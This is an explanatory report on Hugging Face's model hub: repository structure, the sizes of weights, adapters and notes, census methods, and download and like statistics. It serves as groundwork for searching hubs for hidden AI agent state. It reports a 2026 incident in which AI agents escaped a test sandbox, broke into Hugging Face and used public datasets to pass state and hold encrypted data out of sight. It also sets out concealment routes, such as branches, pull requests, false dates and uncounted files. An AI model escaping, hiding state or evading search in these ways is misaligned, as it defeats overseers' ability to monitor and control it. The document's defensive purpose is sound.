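# What model hubs contain: unused, duplicate and dormant repositories as the background to a search for hidden AI agent state

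## Model hubs, repositories and what hidden agent state would look like

A model hub is a website where people publish, version and download AI models. The largest, Hugging Face, held about three million public model repositories in August 2026, and anyone with an account can add one. Companies release models for others to build on, students upload coursework, and researchers upload by-products of their experiments. Most of this material gets almost no attention after the day it is uploaded, so a hub is a plausible place to hide something.

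Somebody might leave files on a model hub from which an AI agent could resume running. An agent here is a program that repeatedly calls an AI model and lets it use tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a task. Whether anyone could find such files depends mostly on what hubs ordinarily contain.

### The parts of a repository

Hugging Face describes its repositories as version-controlled folders based on Git, the system programmers use to track changes in source code. Each saved change is a commit, with a date, an author and a short message. A repository can also have branches, which are parallel versions with a shared past. When an owner deletes a file, earlier commits usually still contain it, so a search that reads only the current file list will miss it.

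Git handles very large files badly, including a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), so hubs keep big files in a separate store and leave a short pointer in the Git folder. The pointer contains the file's length and a fingerprint computed from its contents. Hugging Face's store, Xet, splits files into chunks and avoids storing the same chunk twice. A census of millions of repositories is practical only because an outsider can read the names, sizes and fingerprints of the files in a public repository without downloading them.

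A model repository normally has a model card, a README file that should explain what the model does and where it fails. The card begins with a block of metadata, which the hub uses to make tags for details such as the task, the language, the licence and the model it was derived from. The uploader supplies all of this information and can leave any of it out. The hub also counts likes from logged-in users and estimates how often people or their software downloaded the model over a stated period, but neither number shows who was interested or why.

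Owners also control access to their repositories. Anyone can read a public repository. A gated repository has a public page, but visitors must log in and accept the owner's conditions before they can download the files, and some owners approve each request by hand. Only the owner and people the owner admits can see a private repository. Outsiders cannot count private repositories, so an outside census of "the hub" covers only its public part.

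### Models, datasets and Spaces

Hugging Face has three kinds of repository. Model repositories hold models, dataset repositories hold data for training or testing them, and Spaces hold the code for small apps that can run on the hub's own machines. These labels describe the intended contents, but all three are Git repositories, so an owner can put notes in a dataset repository or model weights in a Space.

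Hugging Face has also added Storage Buckets, which keep no version history and which it recommends for training checkpoints, logs and other intermediate files. An agent's saved state is similar material. But buckets are not repositories, so a count of repositories leaves them out.

Most of the variety among model repositories comes from models derived from other models. A base model is the starting point. A fine-tune is a base model that somebody trained further on new data and published separately, usually at the same size. An adapter is a small file of added weights that works only with its base model. A quantized version is a copy at lower numerical precision, which takes up less space but is somewhat less accurate. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, reports that Hugging Face's security team ran a quantized copy of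 the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from Nvidia's page on the hub, while investigating a break-in in July 2026.

These relations can be combined. A quantized version of a fine-tune of a base model is ordinary, and a popular base model can have a very large number of descendants. A repository's close resemblance to many others is therefore no cause for suspicion.

### Agent state and its size

Agent state means the files an agent would need to resume: weights or an adapter, the code that runs the model and connects it to its tools, a configuration, and stored notes or memory. The largest of these is about a million times the size of the smallest.

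Weights are easy to calculate, because their size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at the common precision of 2 bytes each, needs

8,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 16,000,000,000 bytes, or 16 GB.

The same model takes about 4 GB when quantized to 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB, and one with a trillion takes 2 TB.

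Adapters are much smaller, roughly tens to hundreds of megabytes, because of how the usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), works. Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers. A typical table in an 8-billion-parameter model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries, and fine-tuning can change all of them. A LoRA adapter leaves the table unchanged and learns two thin tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, whose product the software adds to the original. Together, the thin tables have 131,072 entries, less than 1% of the full table. In a common design with 32 layers and seven large tables of varying sizes in each, an adapter for every table has about 42 million entries and takes 84 MB at 2 bytes each. Increasing the width of the thin tables from 16 to 64 raises this to about 336 MB, while an adapter of width 16 that covers only two of the seven tables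 in each layer can be as small as 14 MB.

English text takes roughly one byte per character, so a page of notes is about 3 KB. A configuration file is often smaller, and a simple program to run an agent might take a few tens of kilobytes.

How much of this somebody would have to hide depends on what the agent can get elsewhere. If it runs on an unmodified public model, the configuration need only name that model, and the hidden part is just code and notes. If its behaviour depends on extra training, the hidden part might be an adapter. Only an agent whose weights are available nowhere else needs to hide the full 16 GB, or far more if the model is large. An agent that runs on a company's closed model can store its notes anywhere, but to resume it needs access to that company's servers or a stolen copy of the weights.

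Size also determines where a searcher has to look.

| What the searcher wants to find | Approximate size | What the search has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 8 billion parameters | 16 GB at 2 bytes, 4 GB at 4 bits | Repositories whose files add up to several gigabytes |
| Adapter for such a model | 14 to 340 MB | Repositories of every kind with at least some 10 MB of files |
| Code, configuration and notes | Kilobytes | Every repository, including cards, older commits and repositories with no weights |

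Filtering by size works well for full weights, because the hub lists file sizes and a searcher can discard every small repository without opening it. The filter should use the repository's total size, because publishers routinely split large models into several files. An 8-billion-parameter model, for example, is often stored as four files of up to 5 GB each. Somebody could still defeat the filter by spreading the pieces over many repositories, but they would then have to keep track of them.

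What survives the filter is hard to judge, however. A 16 GB set of weights from an agent looks from outside like any other fine-tune of the same base model, and nobody can read a model's purpose off a list of numbers. The searcher would have to download it and run it, and even then might not know what to ask. With notes the difficulty is the reverse. A program can read a page of plain text in a fraction of a second, but the page could be anywhere, and size rules out nothing. (Encryption removes even the advantage of legibility.)

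### Why the question arose in 2026

In July 2026, agents escaped an isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices with help from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The board was inside OpenAI's own infrastructure, but if agents can write to a hub without permission, they might leave data there too.

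In its August technical report, OpenAI describes agents that used public Hugging Face datasets to hold commands, results and encrypted private data. It also mentions repositories that agents created themselves, in a separate episode in May and again in July, and an app that one agent set up as a Space. METR found agents "passing state back and forth to each other" through Hugging Face datasets, among other places, but judged that all such side channels together carried a small minority of the agents' communication.

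METR uses "state" here to include shared working files, so in the loosest sense parts of agent state did pass through hub repositories. As of October 2026, no known account reports that weights, an adapter or a complete set of files for resuming an agent were left in a hub repository.

That absence is weak evidence, because none of the investigators describes searching the hub for such files. The extent of the compromise was outside METR's remit, and its staff worked from message-board data and agents' transcripts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and noze gives the same finding from the company's fuller timeline of 27 July. But finding no tampering with existing repositories does not rule out uploads of new ones, and the disclosure came out before OpenAI had connected its own agents to the attack.

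The incident bears on which row of the table deserves attention. According to METR, on the morning of 9 July an agent gave a compressed file of its findings to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newer agent took over the research and later directed work by hundreds of others. It didn't need weights from the first agent because OpenAI was already running the model for both. The agents used the message board for the handover, but they could have used a dataset repository instead.

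Such material takes up little space, even in bulk. METR's copy of the board has about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, and the fragments METR prints are about 200 characters each. If those are typical, several days of correspondence among 1,200 agents takes up about 240 MB, less than one large adapter. Where OpenAI specifies the kind of repository the agents used, it names datasets and a Space. A search limited to model repositories, or to large files, would have missed most of what the agents are known to have left.

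### The question for a census

A public repository used to hide agent state would probably have few downloads and no likes. Its model card might be missing or copied from another model. It might contain no weights, or the weights of a well-known model with a few small files added, and it might receive no commits after the first day or two.

All of this is also true of a failed upload, a finished class exercise or a test that its owner forgot. Files that look like an agent's memory can also be innocent, because people publish records of agent runs for research. The documentation menu on Hugging Face's *Models* page lists agent traces under datasets, and the July agents sought, among other things, a gated dataset on the hub of recorded runs by another company's model.

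A careful hider could make a repository look maintained by writing a decent card, collecting a few likes and updating the files every month. Counts of neglected repositories would miss that disguise, so they cannot set an upper limit on how much is hidden on a hub. They do measure how many repositories a hider who makes no such effort could blend in with, which is the case for which public data exist.

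Measurements of a hub can show how many repositories look, from the outside, like one that hides something. If there were only a few hundred, a small team could open them all. If there are millions, almost all of them will be harmless, and a searcher will need some further reason to choose which ones to open.

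## Counting the repositories

Anyone can count the public models on Hugging Face. The hub has an API (application programming interface), a set of web addresses that return data to programs, and one of these addresses returns the list of public model repositories. A snapshot is a copy of this list made at a stated date, with any details the collector adds. It is harder to know what the total covers, because the list leaves out several places where somebody could keep files.

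### How to take a snapshot

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, took a snapshot on 28 February 2026 because they wanted to know what popular models have in common. Their steps are close to what any census of the hub would need:

1. They requested the first page of the model list, with 1,000 entries to a page. Each entry has basic facts such as the model's identifier (its owner's name followed by its own), its creation date, its downloads and its likes.
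2. Each page comes with a link to the next one. Their program followed these links to the end of the list, which at this size means about 2,670 pages.
3. For every model, they requested a fuller set of details and, separately, the file tree of the main branch, which gives the name and size of each file.
4. They downloaded every model card.
5. They removed repeated identifiers.

The list had 2,669,509 entries. Nine were repeats, which left 2,669,500 models.

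The repeats probably arose because the list changed while the program was reading it. If a repository moves down the list from a page the program has read to one it hasn't, the program records it twice. If a repository moves up the list in the opposite way, the program misses it. A collector can't see which repositories were missed, but nine repeats in 2.67 million entries suggest that there are few, as long as repositories move up about as often as they move down.

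The list takes about 2,670 requests, while steps 3 and 4, at three requests per model, take about 8 million. At ten requests a second, a program would finish the list in under five minutes and then need more than nine days for the rest. Hugging Face limits how fast users can send requests, so a collector can't just send them faster. In a slow crawl, the date of the snapshot is the date of the list, and some owners will have changed or deleted their repositories before the program requests their files.

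Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, got by with less. They wanted to know which of 1.86 million models derive from which, and the tags in the list already record this. Their first stage was therefore just the list, read page by page. In the second they requested the text of each model's card, one model at a time. The whole collection takes up about 10 GB, and without the cards only about 500 MB, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. (They also consulted Hugging Face's staff, including its in-house librarian, which seems wise for anyone planning millions of requests.)

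Those two stages aren't enough for someone looking for agent state. They can show that an uploader calls a repository a fine-tune of some base model, but not whether it contains 16 GB of weights, a small adapter or only a text file. Only the file tree can show that, so a searcher also has to take the resource-intensive step of retrieving it, as Wu and colleagues did.

Another shortcut is to fetch details only for models that people use. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) collected 2,942,466 model records to study how well publishers document their models. It then kept only the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, partly because of the limits on requests. That was reasonable for the study, since poor documentation matters more when people rely on the model. But a search for hidden agent state that used the same cutoff would cover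 only about 3% of the hub and exclude nearly every repository that might be neglected.

Their records do include the identifier of the latest commit, which would save a searcher a lot of work. Git computes this identifier from the repository's contents and history, so any new commit changes it. Someone who has already read the whole hub can take a second list, compare the identifiers and open only the repositories that are new or changed. However, the comparison covers only the main branch, so it would miss files that a hider adds on another branch.

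### Totals since 2022

Snapshots from different years show how fast the hub has grown.

| Snapshot | Public model repositories | Multiple of the October 2022 total |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 74,970 | 1 |
| March 2023 | 145,306 | 1.9 |
| March 2024 | 555,755 | 7.4 |
| 2025, before September | 1.86 million | 25 |
| 28 February 2026 | 2,669,500 | 36 |
| Mid-2026 | 2,942,466 | 39 |
| August 2026 | 2.96 million | 39 |

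The 2025 row comes from the collection by Laufer and colleagues, which almost certainly predates September of that year. The February 2026 crawl contains 1,935,844 models with creation dates before 1 September 2025, so the hub must have passed 1.86 million models by then. The mid-2026 row comes from Erfan and colleagues.

The August figure is Hugging Face's own, from a report it announced as *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (Hugging Face, 2026). The AI Wire's summary of that report, *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), puts the January total at 2.43 million. The technology research firm theCUBE Research gives the same totals for both months.

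Writers often quote a total without saying when it was counted, though at this rate of growth it is out of date within months. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes a September 2026 Mozilla report that puts the hub at 2.5 million public models, a number the hub had passed before the end of February. The figure is 460,000 below Hugging Face's August count, a gap more than three times the size of the whole hub in March 2023. Hugging Face's own spring report (2026) is also imprecise. It put the number of public models in 2025 at "more than 2 million". The count was 2.43 million, so the description is accurate but of little use for calculating a growth rate.

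Even carefully dated totals can imply different growth rates. From January to the crawl of 28 February, the hub gained about 240,000 models, or at least 4,100 a day. In the little over five months between that crawl and the August count, it gained about 290,000, or roughly 1,900 a day. The totals alone can't show whether people uploaded fewer models after February, owners deleted more, or Hugging Face's count and the list it gives to outsiders don't cover exactly the same repositories, in which case some of the change isn't real. A growth rate is more reliable when both totals come from the same source, or better, from two snapshots taken with the same program.

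### What creation dates can show

There is another way to measure growth, which needs only one snapshot. Each entry in the list has a creation date, so a collector can sort the models by year. This gives 100,576 models created in 2022 and 1,145,805 created in 2025. The daily rate for 2025 is

1,145,805 ÷ 365 ≈ 3,139,

or about 3,100 models a day, roughly two a minute. In that one year people added more than twice as many models as the whole hub had held in March 2024.

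The pace was higher still at the end of the year. Of the models in the February 2026 crawl, 733,656 were created on or after 1 September 2025, which is about 4,050 a day. More than a quarter of all public models were less than six months old, so a searcher who finds a model with hardly any downloads and no recent commits may simply be looking at a new one.

All of these figures count only models that were still on the hub at the time of the snapshot. Some models uploaded in 2025 had already been deleted, so the true number of uploads was higher than 3,100 a day, and later snapshots will include fewer models from that year as owners delete more. This doesn't matter for a search of what is on the hub today. But the figures leave out repositories that somebody used for a few days and then deleted, and an agent might need a repository for no longer than that to hand over its notes.

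The 100,576 models counted as created in 2022 include every surviving model from earlier years. Laufer and colleagues found that Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave that date to every model already on the hub. In the data published with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), which come from a separate snapshot in March 2025, the earliest creation date is also 2 March 2022.

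The table supports this reading. The hub had 74,970 models in October 2022 and 145,306 the following March, so 100,576 is close to the total one would expect on the hub at the end of 2022. By the recorded dates, yearly creations rose about elevenfold between 2022 and 2025. The real increase was larger, because fewer than 100,576 of the surviving models were created in 2022.

Tens of thousands of repositories share a default creation date, which marks a change in Hugging Face's record-keeping. A searcher who didn't know this could conclude that one person had created them all with a script, which is the kind of pattern someone looking for hidden files might hope to find.

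The date of a repository's last change is also unreliable. In the same March 2025 data, the oldest is in October 2012, years before Hugging Face existed. This is probably because Git accepts whatever date the uploader's computer supplies, even if its clock is wrong. Anyone hiding agent state could therefore give a repository a false but plausible date.

Searching by recent creation date also misses repositories that change from private to public. If an owner creates a repository in January, keeps it private and opens it in June, it joins the public list in June with a January date. Comparing the identifiers in an earlier and a later list is a better way to find new arrivals, because it catches every repository that was absent from the earlier list, whatever its creation date.

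### What the list leaves out

The largest omission is private repositories. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, once said there were nearly as many private repositories as public ones. If that is still true of models, there were almost three million private model repositories in August 2026.

Two later figures loosely fit his remark. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reported in July 2026, in *中國開源模型超車美國 全球下載占比41%、熱門前六全包*, that somebody creates a new repository on the hub every seven seconds, or about 12,300 a day. Hugging Face's autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), implies a much lower rate. According to a Chinese news article about the report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), the hub gained about 2 million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026, or about 6,600 a day. If the higher rate includes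 private repositories and the lower one doesn't, nearly half of all new repositories are private. That is a guess, and one of the two figures may just be a careless estimate.

A private repository hides agent state from every searcher except Hugging Face itself. But the agent that resumes later needs a working login or access key to read it, and loses the files if Hugging Face closes the account or the key expires. Anybody can read a public repository without a key, so an agent only needs to remember its name or find it through a search. The agents in OpenAI's July incident used public datasets and encrypted some of what they put there, which kept the encrypted contents secret but not the files' existence. A public census can find files of this kind, at least in principle.

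The second omission is inside the public repositories. Wu and colleagues requested the file tree of the main branch as it stood on the day of the request, which leaves out other branches and older commits. This is the usual choice, and the right one for studying models that people download, because downloads use the main branch by default.

A program can also inspect a repository's other branches and earlier versions, but this takes many more requests. Listing the branches and commits through the API takes at least two more per repository, or nearly 6 million for the models of August 2026. The program must then request the file tree again for each version it inspects, so a repository with 50 commits needs 50 such requests instead of one. Most repositories need few extra requests, because their owners upload everything within a day and never return. Long training runs need the most, because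 the owner may save a new copy of the weights every few hours.

A pull request is a proposed change to a repository. On Hugging Face, any logged-in user can open one on someone else's public repository unless the owner has switched the feature off. The hub stores the proposed files in that repository under a separate reference, which the main file tree doesn't show. Someone could therefore leave files in a well-known company's repository without the company accepting them. A searcher would miss these files by looking only at obscure accounts, or by reading every branch but not the pull requests.

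The figure of 2.96 million counts the public model repositories at one moment. It is only the number of places to start a search, because each repository can contain many versions, and no published snapshot of the hub seems to count those.

### How much data the hub stores

The number of repositories is also a poor measure of their total size. In early 2025 the public models on Hugging Face took up more than 14 petabytes (14 million GB). Subtracting the models created in 2025 from the January 2026 total of 2.43 million gives roughly 1.3 million public models at that time. The average model was about 11 GB, slightly smaller than a 6-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bytes per parameter.

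Few repositories are close to that average. In the February 2026 crawl, about half of the models created before September 2025 are smaller than 300 MiB (about 315 MB). Those roughly 970,000 repositories hold at most about 0.3 PB in total, so nearly all the data is in the larger half.

A 2025 forecast predicted that the hub's storage would reach 1 exabyte (1,000 PB) by the end of that year. There seems to be no public total for 2026, but the forecast was almost certainly far too high for public models. To fill 1,000 PB, the 2.43 million models of January 2026 would have needed to average about 410 GB, nearly forty times the average in early 2025 and enough for a model with 200 billion parameters at 2 bytes each.

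A more realistic estimate uses the old average of 11 GB per model, which puts the 2.96 million models of August 2026 at about 32 PB. The true figure could well be higher, because the largest models have grown. The AI Wire gives 2.78 trillion parameters for the biggest open model from a Chinese laboratory in 2026. At 2 bytes per parameter, one copy of that model takes up about 5.6 TB, as much as 500 average repositories. But even three times the estimate is less than a tenth of an exabyte. Datasets, private repositories and old versions would add to the total, and if the forecast was meant to include them, it may have been less wrong than it looks.

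Ai2 (2026), a non-profit AI research institute, announced in August 2026 that Hugging Face was roughly tripling the institute's storage allowance to nearly 2 PB. That is about a seventh of the space that all the public models on the hub took up in early 2025. The allowance covers datasets as well as models, and Ai2 may not have filled it.

Storage totals also depend on the method of counting. An outsider can only add up the file sizes listed in the file trees, which counts a file again each time somebody uploads a copy. Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, doesn't store the copies again, so the data on its disks can be much smaller than the sum of the listed sizes. A collector who adds up only the main branches will also miss older versions, which makes the total lower. Two totals for the same day could therefore differ widely without either being wrong, and a storage figure is hard to use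 unless its publisher explains whether it includes copies and older versions.

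## Measuring how much each repository is used

Download counts are the usual evidence of whether anyone uses a model. Hugging Face shows one on most model pages and in its list of models. It counts requests for particular files, and which files count varies from one repository to another, so the total is sometimes far above and sometimes far below the number of people who took a copy.

### What the hub counts as a download

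Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for certain files, which *Models Download Stats* calls query files. If it counted requests for every file, one person fetching a large model stored in 30 files would add 30 downloads. The hub's servers count these requests as they answer them, so the user's software doesn't have to report anything.

The usual query file is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's architecture. Most software reads it before loading the weights, so it normally gets one request per load, even when the weights are split across several files. A software library's developers can propose a different rule for repositories tagged with that library. Hugging Face describes the separate rule for datasets in *Datasets Download Stats*.

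| Repository | What adds a download |
|---|---|
| Model with no library stated | A request for config.json or one of three similar configuration files |
| Model for NeMo, an Nvidia toolkit | A request for any file ending in .nemo |
| Model for Diffusers, an image-generation library | A request for model_index.json, or for a weights file in the top folder |
| Model in GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file | A request for any GGUF file |
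| Dataset | All files that one internet address fetches within five minutes, counted once |

The Diffusers rule has two parts because the library reads model_index.json, while users of other image programs often download the weights file by hand. Weights in subfolders don't count, since the library fetches those too and a single load would then be counted as several downloads.

The GGUF rule can overcount, because somebody who copies a whole repository with twelve GGUF files adds twelve downloads. Publishers often offer the same model at several levels of precision, with one file for each, and most users take only one.

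The hub can count a download even when no one receives a file. It counts both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only details such as the file's size and version. Programs often send a HEAD request to check whether their copy is current, so a server that loads a model from its own disk every morning can add a download each time.

### How a used model can show zero

Owners regularly ask on Hugging Face's forum why a model they know people use shows no downloads. A reply in the thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* gives two common causes. The repository may have no query file, so the hub has nothing to count, or people may use a program that fetches only the weights and skips the query file.

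Adapter downloads seem prone to going uncounted. In another thread, *Downloads not being tracked*, a user who had published several LoRA adapters found that the hub counted downloads for only some of them. Adding a config.json helped, but the user believed that downloads of the weights file alone were still not counted. The Diffusers rule should have counted those downloads, so perhaps the uncounted adapters lacked the Diffusers tag.

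Because of the same gap, download counts could miss an agent's visits. If an agent kept its notes as text files in a model repository, it could read them every hour for a year and the page would still show zero downloads, because text files aren't query files. In a dataset repository, where every file counts, hourly visits would count as 720 downloads in 30 days.

The owner of a model repository has some control over its download count. Leaving out config.json keeps the count low, and a library tag whose counting rule depends on files the repository doesn't have might do the same. A count of zero is therefore weaker evidence of disuse when a repository has an unusual set of files. A searcher should check the file tree for a query file before relying on the count.

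### How automated requests inflate a count

The most-downloaded model on the hub is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. The AI Wire reports 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, or about 7.3 million a day. Most of these probably come from programs that download the model again each time a server starts or a test runs, and hardly any can come from people deciding to try it.

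*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of download records by Longpre and colleagues, documents a model that is downloaded for software testing but hardly used for anything else. The model is OPT-125M, a small and outdated one from Meta. Automated tests for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, download it whenever programmers change vLLM's code.

Such routines can run for years without anyone revising them, which favours old models. According to The AI Wire, none of the 25 most-downloaded models dates from 2026 and thirteen date from 2022. (Some of the thirteen may be older still, because of the default creation date in March 2022.)

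A census of the hub can also inflate download counts. Listing the models adds no downloads, but opening config.json in every repository adds one to each ordinary model. The extra download matters most for models that nobody else has downloaded in months, because it may be the only one in the next snapshot.

Anyone can also inflate a repository's download count on purpose. A script that requests config.json a few hundred times would lift a repository above most of the thresholds researchers use, unless Hugging Face detects and removes the requests.

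### The 30-day count and the lifetime count

The hub keeps two download counts for each model. The model's page shows downloads over the last 30 days, which the API returns simply as "downloads". The lifetime total is "downloadsAllTime", which a collector has to request explicitly. Many published figures are not labelled as one or the other.

Lifetime and 30-day download counts can differ greatly for older models. A model with 50,000 downloads in 2023 and none since has a lifetime count of 50,000 and a 30-day count of zero. Such gaps are common because interest usually peaks soon after release. Hugging Face's spring report puts the average period of engagement at about six weeks, so a 30-day count taken on an arbitrary date will come after interest in most models has faded.

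A lifetime download count can fall. In a July 2026 forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user describes totals that dropped from one day to the next. Someone suggests in reply treating the drops as revisions of the counter, and adds that outsiders can't tell whether a correction, a filter or a fault caused them. Subtracting an older snapshot from a newer one to find the downloads in between may therefore give a negative number.

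Download counts can also appear to conflict because they cover different periods. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* (2026) contrasts Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion downloads for its Qwen models with the 2.05 billion that Hugging Face counted. But Hugging Face's number covers only 2026, while Alibaba's wording suggests a running total. Alibaba also distributes Qwen through its own hub, ModelScope, where Hugging Face can't count downloads. The gap between the two numbers therefore doesn't show that Alibaba's claim is inflated, though it may be.

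### How unevenly use is spread

In August 2026, according to the summer report from Hugging Face that The AI Wire summarises, 85.6% of public models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. At the other end, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Applied to 2.96 million models, these shares give

2,960,000 × 0.856 ≈ 2,530,000 little-used models, and

2,960,000 × 0.015 ≈ 44,000 models with nearly all the use.

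The remaining 380,000 or so have at least 200 downloads each but add very little to the total. theCUBE Research repeats these percentages, but it presumably took them from the same report, so this doesn't confirm them.

The 2.53 million little-used models have at most 199 downloads each, so together they have at most about 504 million. The ten most popular models exceed that in a month. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* (2026), examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July. The most popular, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the sample's total of about 2.8 billion. The top ten had 24.8%, or roughly 700 million. These are almost certainly 30-day counts, since the leading model had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about 220 million a month.

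Use is very uneven even within this small group. Friedman found that the top 100 models had 53.4% of the sample's downloads and the top 500 had 79.1%, which leaves about a fifth for the other 2,500. Most writing about open models concerns the heavily used ones. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), for example, traces the adoption of about 1,500 leading language models, or 0.05% of all the models on Hugging Face.

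The pattern was much the same when the hub was an eighth of its present size. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, collected data on 348,181 models in October 2023 and found that 71% of them, or about 247,000, had no downloads, while 1% had 99% of the downloads. They took the numbers from the API's ordinary list, so "no downloads" probably means none in the previous 30 days.

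They also measured use without relying on download counts, by checking which models people had built into Spaces. At least half of the models that appeared in any Space appeared in only one. Just three appeared in 1,000 or more, led by a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion with 1,747. Quirks of the download counter can't explain this result, so use really is uneven, even if the exact percentages are doubtful.

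Low counts are especially common among very large models. The AI Wire reports that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads, while those with more than 100 billion have 1%. This is partly because people publish far more small models. Among the ten leading models in each size class in Hugging Face's spring report, the typical model with 1 to 9 billion parameters has only about four times as many downloads as the typical one with more than 100 billion. Either way, it is ordinary for a searcher to find hundreds of gigabytes of weights that almost nobody downloads.

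### What the download logs add

Public counters show only a total, but Hugging Face's own records show when the downloads happened. Longpre and colleagues obtained weekly records for June 2020 to August 2025 and removed much of the repetition by counting at most one download per user per model per day. A test that loads the same model 1,000 times in a day therefore adds one download, but if it runs every day it still adds 365 a year.

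This rule greatly reduces the download counts. The logs contain 2.2 billion downloads over five years for all the models analysed, though the paper elsewhere puts the hub's total at 1.7 billion. The public counter recorded 1.55 billion for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone in seven months of 2026. Traffic has grown since the logs end, but much of the difference must come from repeated requests, so totals from the logs and the public counter are not comparable.

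The researchers next dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads. Of 1.88 million models, 851,000 remained, and these had 97.6% of all downloads. The other 1.03 million shared 2.4%, an average of 40 to 50 downloads each, depending on which download total one uses. The typical model in this group may therefore have had some downloads, but an average can't show how many models had none, and programs that crawl the whole hub probably made some of the downloads.

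To study the most popular models more closely, they took the 200 most-downloaded models of each week for 265 weeks. This produced 2,875 different models, rather than the 53,000 there would have been without repeats, because the same models kept reappearing. Those 2,875 models had 49.6% of all downloads.

Removing repeat downloads within a day still leaves those from old software that requests the same model day after day. The main analysis therefore counts a download only if it happened within a year of the model's creation. Longpre and colleagues also tried a six-month limit and no limit. All three versions show use spreading out over more models in the early years and concentrating again in 2025, but without a limit the older models dominate.

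The top ten in their ranking of all-time downloads, which is subject to the one-year limit, includes famous models such as BERT and Stable Diffusion. It also includes repositories called "fav_models", "misc" and "dependencies", each with 0.8% or 0.9% of the total. These look like personal folders containing files that other people's software presumably came to rely on, so an uninformative name is weak evidence that a repository is neglected. Heavy use is not limited to companies' models either, since users with no affiliation published the models behind 38.7% of these downloads.

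### Why the published shares seem to clash

According to Hugging Face's spring report from March 2026, "approximately half" of all models had fewer than 200 total downloads. Five months later, the share was 85.6%. Erfan and colleagues found that only 3.3% of models in a mid-2026 snapshot had more than 100 downloads. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the periods and populations measured.

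The spring figure almost certainly comes from the download logs, in which 1.03 million of 1.88 million models (55%, or about half) had fewer than 200 downloads. The spring report also credits the 200 most-downloaded models with 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues found exactly that share for the 2,875 models that appeared in any week's top 200, so somebody seems to have mistaken the weekly lists for a single one. The "half" therefore describes the hub in August 2025, with at most one download counted per user per day.

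The 3.3% figure probably counts downloads over 30 days. Erfan and colleagues don't name a period where they describe their filter, but a lifetime count would contradict the summer report. If 14.4% of models have 200 or more lifetime downloads, at least that many, over 420,000 models, must have more than 100, yet Erfan and colleagues kept only 97,940. The API's ordinary download field covers 30 days, so using it would explain the much smaller number.

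Nothing published so far seems to explain the remaining gap between 55% and 85.6%. Growth can't account for it, because even if every model added between the two counts had fewer than 200 downloads, the little-used share would have risen only to 71%. The logs contain 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads by August 2025, while the summer report implies only about 426,000 a year later. Deletions could explain that difference only if owners had removed some 425,000 of these more popular models in a year.

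Counting each user only once a day should make the numbers in the logs lower than the public ones, so it doesn't explain why they are higher either. Only Hugging Face could settle the reason, but one possibility is that the logs include requests for files that the public counter ignores, which would give a higher count to models without a query file. Another is that Hugging Face's "lifetime" total leaves out some early downloads or has since been revised.

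| Source | Models covered | Period and method | Share with little use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osborne and colleagues | 348,181 in October 2023 | Probably 30 days, public counter | 71% with none |
| Longpre and colleagues | 1.88 million up to August 2025 | June 2020 to August 2025, one per user, model and day | 55% under 200 |
| Hugging Face's spring report | Probably the same 1.88 million | Probably the same logs | "Approximately half" under 200 |
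| Erfan and colleagues | 2,942,466 in mid-2026 | Probably 30 days, public counter | 96.7% with 100 or fewer |
| Hugging Face's summer report | 2.96 million in August 2026 | Lifetime | 85.6% under 200 |

Either method gives far too many little-used models for people to open by hand, so the disagreement matters less to someone planning a search. Applying the share from the logs to the hub as it was in August 2026 gives 1.6 million such models instead of 2.5 million. The real number on that method is probably higher, because many newer models have had little time to collect downloads.

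### Likes as a second measure

Likes come from logged-in users, so they avoid the main fault of download counts, which include downloads by automated tests. They are also much rarer. In October 2023, Osborne and colleagues found that 91% of models had no likes. The average was 1.14, but only because a few models had thousands. In a later count of 1.92 million models, about 148,000 (7.7%) had at least one like.

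The most downloaded models are often not the most liked. Only one model appears in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes, according to The AI Wire. The most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has 5,156 likes, or one for every 300,000 downloads it received in those seven months. People give likes to new and impressive models in the weeks after release, but don't think about the old model in their company's search engine as long as it works.

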